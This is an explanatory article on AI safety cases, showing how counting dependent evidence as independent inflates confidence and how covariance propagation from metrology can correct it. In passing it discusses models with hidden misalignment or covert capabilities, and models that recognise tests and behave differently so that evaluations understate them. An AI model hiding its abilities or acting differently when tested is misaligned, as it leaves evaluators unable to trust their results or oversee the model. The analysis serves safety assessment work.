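# Combining dependent evidence in an AI safety case: what covariance propagation shows about overcounted confidence

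## Safety cases, confidence and evidence that is counted twice

A safety case is a written argument, backed by test results and other evidence, for trusting a system to be acceptably safe in a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have taken an interest in writing them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A safety case often supports one claim with several arguments. If those arguments depend on the same unproven premise, they can fail together, and an assessor who treats them as independent will be too confident. Measurement scientists face a similar problem when their instruments' errors are correlated. They use a standard rule, covariance propagation, to calculate the uncertainty of a result from the uncertainties of its inputs, how strongly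 the result responds to each input, and how far the inputs' errors vary together. The rule is an obvious one to try on a safety case, though it is less clear that it works there.

### How the parts fit together

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance had until then mostly meant following set rules for a product's design, and accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach. A safety case instead requires the developer to explain why the system is safe, and the reader presumes that it is unsafe until convinced by the explanation.

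Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The top-level claim, the conclusion that the rest of the case supports, is that the system meets this objective. It rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks specified abilities. The evidence comes from test results, outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) and experts' views on which abilities would be dangerous. The scope covers how people will reach the model, which safeguards surround it and the assumptions under which the case holds. One assumption is an allowance for a year of improvement through better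 prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Once real progress has used up the allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

A low test score supports a safety claim only if there is an argument that the score bears on what the model could do in the world. Feakins and colleagues fault one published template for omitting this argument and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The omission matters because the link between score and claim depends on assumptions, including that the test tasks resemble real-world ones and that the testers saw the best the model could do. Such assumptions are easy to leave unstated, and it is even easier to miss that several pieces of evidence depend on the same one.

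Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that some engineers believe they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues argue more narrowly that most work on frontier AI treats the safety case as something to write once the model exists, from tests in which nothing bad happened. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is one piece of evidence among many. Their complaint is also relevant to double counting, because a developer who gathers evidence only by testing the finished model has fewer chances to find evidence of a different kind.

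### Where developers and governments stand in late 2026

Feakins and colleagues record that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are organisation-wide plans for assessing and limiting risk. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches, including one for a cyber inability argument. In September 2026, OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation will be hard. Under its guidelines, a second person writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in each safety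 case, and any senior reviewer can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to being a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims with supporting sub-claims and a list of limitations. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on these reports and on their external review. So far, that review has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to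 veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could check the report's reasoning much better than the facts behind it.

Legislators have mostly asked for things similar to a safety case rather than for a safety case itself. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach of California's SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). However, a safety framework covers a whole organisation, while a safety case has to make an argument about one system. In the European Union, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to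 demand documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and need not disclose these as decisions. How to combine two test results is another such decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices line up with both the Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

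Britain, where the safety case began, has no law on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. If Parliament fills those gaps, officials will have to read safety arguments that rest on several pieces of evidence and judge how strong that evidence is when combined.

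### Doubt about the system and doubt about the argument

Confidence here means the assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. An assessor who is 95% confident that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes has a doubt of 5%. The claim may contain a probability of its own, which is easily confused with the assessor's confidence in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that such forecasts fail one time in twenty, so the forecaster can add a confidence of 95%, which measures how reliable the forecasting is and is not part of the forecast itself.

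A safety case has a corresponding split between uncertainty about the system and uncertainty about the argument. "The chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year" is a claim about how the system will behave. An assessor might be 60% or 99% confident in that claim, depending on how good the argument is. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between making a sweeping claim (the system poses no cyber risk at all) with modest confidence and making a weaker claim (harm above a given size has at most a given chance) with more confidence.

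A published review shows how the two kinds of uncertainty differ. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. The review criticizes the argument and does not claim that the risk was high, so the risk may still have been very low. Pointing out that no catastrophe had followed would not have repaired the argument.

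High confidence is hard to reach with a single chain of reasoning. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of a cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each. They suggest that confidence might improve if several diverse arguments supported the same claim. Each such argument, with its own evidence and assumptions, is called a leg. For the bridge, a hand calculation of the stresses and a computer simulation would be two legs. If both take the grade of steel from the same delivery note, the accuracy of that note is a shared assumption, which is a premise that two or more legs depend on and whose failure weakens all of them.

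Anthropic's August report has this structure, or something very like it. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term refers to a model having dangerous aims that operate across most situations and that nobody has noticed. Four sub-claims support Claim 3. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with deliberately corrupted training and an examination of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". The phrase "very unlikely" appears in none of the four headings. The extra strength comes from combining the sub-claims, and how much of it is justified depends on how independent they are.

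The four sub-claims are not wholly separate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum guide to the report, identifies Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, as the claim that many later ones depend on. The later claims treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, and this inference fails if models can misbehave in secret. On the guide's reading, the sub-claim about earlier models assumes Claim 1 outright. The guide's author thinks the sub-claim about corrupted training is weak but finds the four persuasive together. This reaction is natural, but it is also where overcounting would occur. Anthropic acknowledges the danger, listing first among the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, but the danger is harder to quantify.

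### Two passes and one assumption

A hypothetical example with invented numbers makes the problem small enough to calculate. The claim is that a model's ability at some dangerous task is below a threshold. Anthropic makes a claim like this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, since followed by version 5.2. The company judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The example leaves the task unnamed because a claim of inability would not be credible for cyberattack. The same card describes the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might meet the company's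 "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The safety case has two legs. One is an automated task suite, in which software sets the model a large number of tasks and scores the answers. The other is a trial with human users, who attempt the dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's help. Each leg yields an estimate of the model's ability 2 units below the threshold, on an arbitrary scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is the typical size of the error, and here it takes in everything that the assessor thinks could throw the estimate off. If the error follows the normal, bell-shaped curve and the assessor had no leaning beforehand, one leg alone gives a confidence of about 97.7% and a doubt of about 2.3%. (These two figures, like the example, are an illustration and come from no real evaluation.)

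Both legs assume full elicitation, meaning that testing draws out a model's full ability, so a low score reflects low ability. Elicitation can fail because of poor prompts or missing tools, or because the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes, and the OpenAI guidelines, as 卜 reports, call for tracking it during training. Either kind of failure would make the model look weaker than it is, and could do so in both the task suite and the human trial, particularly if one team prepared the model for both.

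Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees has a variance of 4 square degrees. Each leg in the example has a variance of 1. Covariance measures how far two errors vary together. It is the average product of the two errors after subtracting each error's own average. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall have a positive covariance because they read high on the same afternoons. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it has no units and lies between -1 and 1. If each thermometer has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and their covariance is 3 square degrees, the correlation is 3 / (2 × 2), or 0.75.

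After the task suite gives a low score, the assessor still has some doubt. Some of it is specific to the suite, whose tasks may be too artificial or whose scoring software may mark good answers wrong. The rest is about elicitation, since perhaps nobody has yet seen what the model can do. The human trial then gives the same result. Because the trial used real people and a different way of scoring, it greatly reduces the worry about artificial tasks. But it leaves the doubt about elicitation almost unchanged, because a model that nobody had properly elicited would have produced a low result in the trial too. The assessor therefore learns something from the trial, but less than from one whose possible faults had nothing to do with the suite's.

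An assessor who treats the two legs as independent ignores this, and in effect assumes that elicitation would have to fail twice, for unrelated reasons, before both legs could mislead, when a single failure would be enough. The assessor then counts the low chance of that failure in favour of the claim twice, once with the task suite and again with the human trial, although both depend on the same untested assumption.

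The more of the error that comes from the shared source, the less the second pass adds. If elicitation were the only possible source of error, and it affected both legs equally, the trial would repeat the suite and add nothing. The second pass would have its full value if elicitation could not go wrong and the legs shared no other weakness. Any real pair of tests falls between these extremes, and the correlation between their errors seems like the natural measure of where.

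A covariance calculation might show an assessor how much less the two passes should count. Laboratories have long used this arithmetic routinely, but nobody seems to have applied it to a published AI safety case. One reason for caution is that a thermometer on a sunny wall can read high by any amount, whereas the claim that "the testers drew out the model's full ability" seems to be either true or false.

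## Deciding which kind of combination the argument makes

Before working out how a shared assumption affects a safety case, an assessor has to know how the case combines its support. A claim usually rests on several items, which combine at a junction. At some junctions, every item has to be true for the claim to follow. At others, each item is a separate leg that would support the claim by itself. Sometimes the items are several estimates of one quantity, like the readings of two thermometers. The calculations for these three kinds differ so much that misclassifying a junction can do more damage than getting the probabilities wrong.

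A rough test is to imagine that one item is worthless and ask whether the others still support the claim. Suppose a developer claims that it can contain a misuse incident within two days because its staff will detect the incident in one day and shut the model down in another. If nobody detects the incident, nobody starts the shutdown and the claim fails, so these are subclaims that must all hold. If the human trial in the earlier example were worthless, the automated task suite would still support the claim that the model's ability is below the threshold, so the trial and the suite are legs.

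The task suite and the trial can also be treated as estimates of one quantity, because each yields a figure for the model's ability with a standard deviation. The choice depends on what the evidence supplies. If the assessor has only two verdicts of "below the threshold" and a probability that each is right, the suite and the trial are legs. If the assessor has two numbers on a common scale, they can be averaged, and covariance propagation gives the error of the average. The rules below work on probabilities that claims are true, so they suit legs, and also subclaims that must all hold.

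Real safety cases mix these kinds of combination. Each leg of the argument depends on conditions that must all hold, and full elicitation is a condition for both the task suite and the trial.

The diagrams in a safety case seldom show which kind of combination the argument makes. Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which links boxes for claims and evidence with arrows. As Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, experts using the notation must judge whether the items below a claim must all hold or offer alternative support, and how far they depend on one another. Their scheme separates the combination of different claims from the "fusion" of several sources on the same claim. It has one fusion rule for independent evidence, under which uncertainty shrinks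 with each new source, and another for dependent evidence, which takes an average.

Herd and colleagues count two opinions as independent if they come from distinct bodies of information. Read literally, that definition would count the task suite and the trial as independent because they share no data, even though a single failure of elicitation would undermine both. Under their treatment of assumptions, an assessor could avoid this problem by leaving both legs conditional on full elicitation and accounting for the doubt about elicitation once, in the claim they support.

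### The same dependence, opposite errors

Take two statements, A and B, each with a 90% chance of being true. (The figures are invented.) If A and B are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that both are false is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that they depend on each other positively, so that the truth of one makes the truth of the other more likely. Score each statement 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let *c* be the covariance of the two scores. Then:

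P(both true) = P(A) × P(B) + *c*

P(both false) = (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) + *c*

The same *c* appears in both lines. A score with a 90% chance of being 1 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a correlation of 0.5 makes *c* equal to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045. The chance that both statements are true rises from 81% to 85.5%, and the chance that both are false from 1% to 5.5%.

If A and B are subclaims that must both hold, the first line gives the confidence in the claim above them. An assessor who simply multiplied the two confidences would report 81% instead of 85.5%, which errs on the side of caution. For two legs, let A be the statement that the first leg establishes the claim, and B the statement that the second does. The claim loses its support only if both legs fail, so the second line gives the doubt. An assessor who multiplied the two doubts would report 1% instead of 5.5%. The error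 is 4.5 percentage points in both cases, but for the legs it is dangerous because it understates the doubt by a factor of five and a half.

### Rules for each kind of junction

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a rule for each of several kinds of junction. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking safety cases. Assessors using it judge whether the argument is logically sound before anyone calculates a probability.

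For subclaims that must all hold, the simplest rule is to multiply the confidences, which is exact if the subclaims are independent. Adding the doubts is more cautious. With doubts of 5% and 10% in two subclaims, the doubt in the claim above them is at most 15%, however the subclaims depend on each other (a Fréchet bound). Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both rules and now keep them for special circumstances. Both rules lower confidence at every level of the argument, so a large safety case gets a very low figure almost regardless of how good it is.

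For legs, they use the product of doubts. They picture all the ways the claim could be false as a rectangle, and each leg rules out part of it. The confidence from two legs is the area that either covers, which is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap. If the legs are independent, the overlap is the product of the two confidences, and the area that neither covers is the product of the two doubts.

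Bloomfield and Rushby apply their rules to three items with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | Where it applies | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Subclaims that must all hold, with any dependence | At least 55% |
| Product of confidences | Subclaims that must all hold and are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | Subclaims that must all hold, each judged on the basis that the earlier ones do | 76.1% |
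| Weighted partitions | Subclaims that each cover a different situation | 86.5% |
| Highest single confidence | Legs that overlap completely | 90% |
| Product of doubts | Independent legs | 99.7% |

The conditional chain needs two extra inputs. Here, confidence in the second item rises to 89% if the first holds, and confidence in the third rises to 95% if the first two hold. The partitions have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The results still differ widely. An assessor who mistook three subclaims that must all hold for three independent legs would report near certainty when the confidence should be about 61%.

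Weighted partitions need more care than the table suggests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% that the system handles each. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. But a widely used AI model will probably meet all three, so a claim that it will cause no catastrophe in a year of use is true only if it handles all of them. If these are independent subclaims that must all hold, the combined confidence is only 68.4%.

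### Where the independence assumption goes

Multiplying doubts relies heavily on independence, so Bloomfield and Rushby make that assumption explicit. Each step in an Assurance 2.0 argument can have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound, and the assessor multiplies the step's confidence by the confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, two legs of evidence support the claim that a piece of software has no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis (automated inspection of the code without running it) gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. If the assessor is only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the legs are diverse and independent enough, the overall confidence falls to about 89.5%.

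This is lower than the 95% that testing gave by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby take it as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but their arithmetic implies that adding the second leg reduces confidence, which can't be right. Multiplying by 90% assumes that both legs are worthless if they are not independent, when two legs that overlap completely would still leave 95%. An assessor who weighted the 99.5% figure by 90% and the 95% figure by 10% would get 99.05%. The doubt is then 0.95%, nearly twice the 0.5% that independence implied, which seems a more sensible penalty.

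Multiplication makes sense for a condition that must hold for either leg to count, such as full elicitation. The right arithmetic therefore depends on whether the sideclaim states that the legs are independent or that testing drew out the model's full ability. The second claim is also easier to investigate.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that there is more room for violations of independence when confidence in the legs is low. Two legs at 49% give 74% combined confidence when their doubts are multiplied, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. This is true in percentage points of confidence, but the proportional increase in doubt, which is what matters for a serious hazard, is larger when confidence is high. Complete overlap roughly doubles the doubt for the 49% legs, from 26% to 51%, but raises it tenfold for the legs at 95% and 90%, from 0.5% to 5%. A shared assumption can therefore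 multiply the doubt by more in a strong safety case than in a weak one.

How much a second leg can add also depends on how surprising its result would be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, derive a formula for a claim C and two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2:

P(C given E1 and E2) / P(C given E1) = P(E2 given C and E1) / P(E2 given E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence. It is large only if E2 would be surprising given E1 alone but unsurprising given both E1 and the claim. The paper concludes that someone who already has successful tests should look for a different kind of evidence instead of running more tests.

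In the hypothetical case, suppose that a low score on the task suite has left the assessor 90% confident that the model falls short of the threshold, and that a model which really does fall short is certain to do badly in the human trial. What matters then is how often a capable model that had slipped past the suite would slip past the trial as well. If the chance is 10%, a poor trial result raises confidence to 98.9%. If it is 50%, because the usual reason for slipping past either is failed elicitation, confidence rises only to 94.7%. (These are illustrative calculations with invented inputs.)

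When a junction is too complicated for any of these rules, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others, with a probability table for each fact. Their example is software that has passed its tests. The test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, comes from the same specification as the software, so an error in the specification can corrupt both. With probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air", a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time. That falls to 13% if the developer first requires the specification to do well on a testability check. The improvement comes from checking the shared specification, since the rest of the testing stays the same.

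### A shutdown plan with three steps

The cyber misuse fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined has seven components, which are subclaims that must all hold. Together they support the claim that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within five days of detection, and the model has to go offline within a day of the top-level claim becoming false. Each of these three steps has its evidence and a sideclaim, and the seventh component is a sideclaim that no time is lost between the steps.

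If the target is 95% confidence, the sum-of-doubts rule splits the permitted 5% doubt equally among the seven, so each needs 99.29% confidence. Under the product rule, each needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is 99.27%. The rules nearly agree because the doubts are small. But two independent legs could reach 95% with only about 78% confidence in each. That makes legs very attractive to a developer struggling to reach a target, but if the two legs always fail together, the confidence stays at about 78%.

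The two rules diverge when the inputs are weaker. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues put confidence in detection at 48%, in revision of the safety case at 81% and in removal of the model at 56%. Each figure is a product; the 48%, for example, comes from 60% for the evidence and 80% for its sideclaim. The doubts total more than 100%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. The product rule gives about 20%, or 17% in their more exact table, which includes 80% confidence that there is no delay between steps. Bloomfield and Rushby leave that factor out when they repeat the calculation, and get 21.8%.

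Barrett and colleagues doubt that the three steps are independent, since the same team, budget and research may serve all of them. They suggest that assuming independence helps explain why the results are so low. They are right about the product rule, which understates confidence because a good team makes success at every step more likely. But they are wrong to list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts. That rule gives a valid lower limit on confidence under any dependence, and the limit is exact when no two of the failures can happen together.

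Bloomfield and Rushby reinterpret the example as a conditional chain. The second step is defined as revision within five days of detection, so its probability is conditional on detection. The third step's probability is likewise conditional on the first two. Confidence in the whole chain is then the probability of detection, times the probability of revision given detection, times the probability of removal given both. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the answer is now exact instead of an approximation that needs independence.

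The rereading is mathematically correct, but whether it fits the numbers depends on what the person who supplied them had in mind. Someone who judged the revision team on its own, without considering that successful detection should raise confidence in the whole company, has not given the conditional probability that the chain needs, so the product is still too low. An assessor can avoid this by asking for the second figure as a conditional probability: "Suppose that monitoring has just caught the attack in time. How confident are you now that the revision will be on time?"

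### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Some safety researchers think that calculations like these do more harm than good. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for NASA. They changed some inputs in the inventors' published worked examples and looked for implausible results. They found such results for nine techniques. For the other three, they had no worked example that was a fair starting point.

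One of their targets was a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng for the argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument depends on that list of hazards being complete. With 85% confidence that it was, the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and the result rose to 90.0%. When they cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. They call it implausible that anyone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would be 86% confident in the system's safety.

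Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such techniques combine two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is, and that probability is poorly suited to the first. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor who had almost no confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. Their 2025 rules would also have given a sensible number. Completeness of the list is a sideclaim, so with 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, the result would be 76.5% if confidence in the list's completeness were 85%, 89.9% if it were 99.9%, and close to zero if it were 0.1%.

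That answers the counterexample about the hazard list, but it is a weaker reply to another of Graydon and Holloway's complaints, that strong support for many hazards can hide a failure in one. In a case with 21 hazards, one technique's score for the sufficiency of the evidence fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 when the proof for one hazard turned out to be void. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, react little to one weak subclaim among many, and they rely on the earlier logical check to catch it. But they don't state how low confidence in a subclaim must be for it to fail that check. They calculate with legs at 49% and with Barrett and colleagues' detection step at 48%, and it is hard to see how anyone could first have judged those subclaims true.

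Their own software example, in which a second leg lowers confidence from 95% to 89.5%, is also the sort of implausible result that Graydon and Holloway looked for, though it errs on the safe side. The logical check also does little to prevent double counting, because the argument will pass if an assessor believes that elicitation was full and judges each leg sound. The only protection is the sideclaim about what the legs have in common, and it works only if someone writes it down and questions it.

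Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that different people who assess the same argument get similar results, that different but acceptable arguments for the same system score alike, and that low confidence is followed by more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no study of this kind, so the objection stands. The evidence available in 2016 was limited. Only two of the twelve techniques had been assessed empirically, one in a survey of 21 experts and the other in an experiment in which 31 students judged short arguments on verbal scales. When the students judged the same conclusion a second time, their answers typically moved by 0.6 to 1.0 of a step.

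Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) identify the effort required as another obstacle. They model how the effort of applying three such methods grows with the size of the argument, so that researchers can estimate it before asking anyone to use one.

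Bloomfield and Rushby want the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and for seeing how confidence is spread across a case. Checking for double counting is one such comparison. The assessor calculates the same case twice from the same inputs, once with independent legs and once with legs that can fail together. Even if both results are rough, a tenfold difference in doubt is a good reason to investigate the shared assumption. But the difference depends on how strongly the assessor believes the legs are linked, which may be the hardest input to estimate.

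## Turning a shared assumption into a covariance and propagating it

When both legs of a safety case estimate the same quantity, an assessor can average the estimates and use covariance propagation to find how far off the average is likely to be. The rule appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the lightly corrected 1995 edition of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), now maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). In 1977 the Comité International des Poids et Mesures, the world's highest authority on measurement, recognised that laboratories had no common way of stating uncertainty. Of the 32 national laboratories sent a questionnaire, 21 replied. Almost all of them wanted an international procedure but they did not agree on which one, and the GUM was the eventual outcome.

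### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Laboratories often calculate a quantity Y from several inputs, X₁, X₂ and so on, because they can't measure Y directly. For each input they have an estimate xᵢ and a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), which is the GUM's name for the standard deviation of the estimate. The law of propagation of uncertainty gives the variance of the result, y:

u²(y) = Σ aᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ aᵢ aⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

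u²(y) is the variance of the result, u²(xᵢ) is the variance of one input, and u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance of two inputs. The sensitivity aᵢ is the change in y when xᵢ rises by one unit and the other inputs are held fixed. The first sum runs over all the inputs, and the second runs over all pairs of inputs, counting each pair once. An assessor who finds correlations easier to think about can replace the covariance with the correlation times the two inputs' standard deviations.

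For a weighted sum of two inputs, the law takes a few lines of algebra. Let Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two estimates, each of which averages zero. The error in y is a₁e₁ + a₂e₂, and its square is:

a₁² e₁² + a₂² e₂² + 2 a₁ a₂ e₁ e₂

The variance of y is the average of this expression over all the errors that might have occurred. The average of e₁² is the variance of x₁, the average of e₂² is the variance of x₂, and the average of e₁e₂ is their covariance. So:

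u²(y) = a₁² u²(x₁) + a₂² u²(x₂) + 2 a₁ a₂ u(x₁, x₂)

This derivation does not assume a normal distribution. That assumption matters only when the assessor converts the variance into a confidence figure. The law is exact for a weighted sum. If Y depends on its inputs in a more complicated way, the law approximates the relationship with a straight line near the estimates, and JCGM provides higher-order terms and simulation methods for cases where that approximation is too crude.

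The law suits safety cases for two reasons. It treats uncertainties based on judgement the same way as those based on repeated readings, which is useful because human trials are rarely repeated many times. Using it also requires the assessor to write down what the result depends on. According to *Appendix A. Law of Propagation of Uncertainty*, from the US standards agency NIST, the formula should describe the whole measurement process and include every quantity that could add significant uncertainty. By that standard, a formula that converts a test score into an ability but leaves out elicitation is incomplete.

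*Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty* (van der Veen, Cox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same form as a two-legged safety argument. A technician calibrates a glass thermometer against the average reading of two electronic ones. Each electronic thermometer has a standard uncertainty of about 0.0032 °C, most of which comes from two sources that affect both equally: the reference thermometer used to calibrate them and the unevenness of the water bath. Both sensitivities are one half, so the variance of the average is one quarter of the sum of the two variances and twice the covariance. The standard uncertainty of the average is 0.00294 °C with the covariance and 0.00225 °C without it, so leaving it out would make the technician greatly overestimate how much the second thermometer reduced the uncertainty.

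### One standard, ten resistors

To use the law, an assessor has to find the covariance. An annex to the GUM supplies a rule for the commonest case, in which two estimates depend on the same underlying quantity. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both depend on a set of independent quantities q₁, q₂ and so on. Then:

u(x₁, x₂) = Σ fₖ gₖ u²(qₖ)

where fₖ is the sensitivity of x₁ to qₖ and gₖ the sensitivity of x₂ to qₖ. If only one of the estimates depends on a given quantity, one of the two sensitivities is zero and the term vanishes. Only what the estimates have in common contributes. When each estimate is a plain sum of a shared part and a private part, both sensitivities are 1 and the covariance is just the variance of the shared part.

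This formally represents a shared assumption. u²(qₖ) represents the uncertainty in the assumption, and the sensitivities measure how heavily each leg relies on the assumption.

JCGM illustrates the danger with ten resistors, each nominally 1,000 ohms, that a laboratory calibrates against the same 1,000-ohm standard and then connects in series to make a 10,000-ohm reference. The standard has a certified standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and the comparisons add almost nothing to this. If the standard is 0.1 ohm above its certified value, every resistor is 0.1 ohm above its calibrated value, and the total is off by 1 ohm. The correct standard uncertainty of the total is therefore 10 × 0.1, or 1 ohm. An engineer who assumed independence would add ten variances of 0.01 to get 0.1, take the square root and report 0.32 ohm, which JCGM calls incorrect.

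The law gives the same answer. The ten resistors each have a variance of 0.01, which adds up to 0.1. They form 45 pairs, each with a covariance of 0.01, and the law counts each covariance twice, which adds 0.9. The total variance is 1.0, and the calculation that assumes independence leaves out nine-tenths of it.

In that example the resistors share all their error. JCGM also considers imperfect comparisons, which give each resistor some error of its own. If this private error is as large as the shared one, the correlation between any two resistors falls to 0.5. Each resistor then has a variance of 0.02 ohm², and the ten in series have a standard uncertainty of 1.05 ohms (JCGM does not print this calculation). Assuming independence would give 0.45 ohm, which is still too small by a factor of more than two, because the private errors partly cancel across the ten resistors but the shared error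 does not.

A shared quantity can also cause opposite errors in two estimates. In another of JCGM's examples, a laboratory uses one standard resistor to find both a current and a temperature. If the resistor's true value is higher than its stated value, the calculated current is too high and the calculated temperature is too low, so the covariance is negative. Elicitation seems unlikely to produce a negative covariance, since poor elicitation makes a model look weaker in almost any test.

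JCGM offers a way to avoid covariances. The engineer can treat the standard as an input and write the total as the standard's value times the sum of ten measured ratios. The sensitivity to the standard is then 10, the remaining inputs are independent, and the formula without covariances gives 1 ohm. The assessor of a safety case can likewise keep two correlated legs or include elicitation as an input with its own uncertainty. Both methods give the same answer, but the second makes the assumption visible to anyone who reads the calculation.

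### What it means to leave a covariance out

Van der Veen and colleagues report that people often omit covariances in practice, and they point out that omitting one is equivalent to setting it to zero, which needs its own justification. They give an example from chemistry. A certificate for a reference solution lists its pH at several temperatures, and a chemist interpolates to find the pH at a temperature in between. If the chemist treats the certified values as independent, the interpolated value comes out less uncertain than the certified ones. The chemist could then interpolate back to the original temperatures, get a still smaller uncertainty, and continue indefinitely without taking a measurement. A developer who kept adding variants of one task suite, all prepared by the same team, and treated them as independent would gain unwarranted confidence in much the same way.

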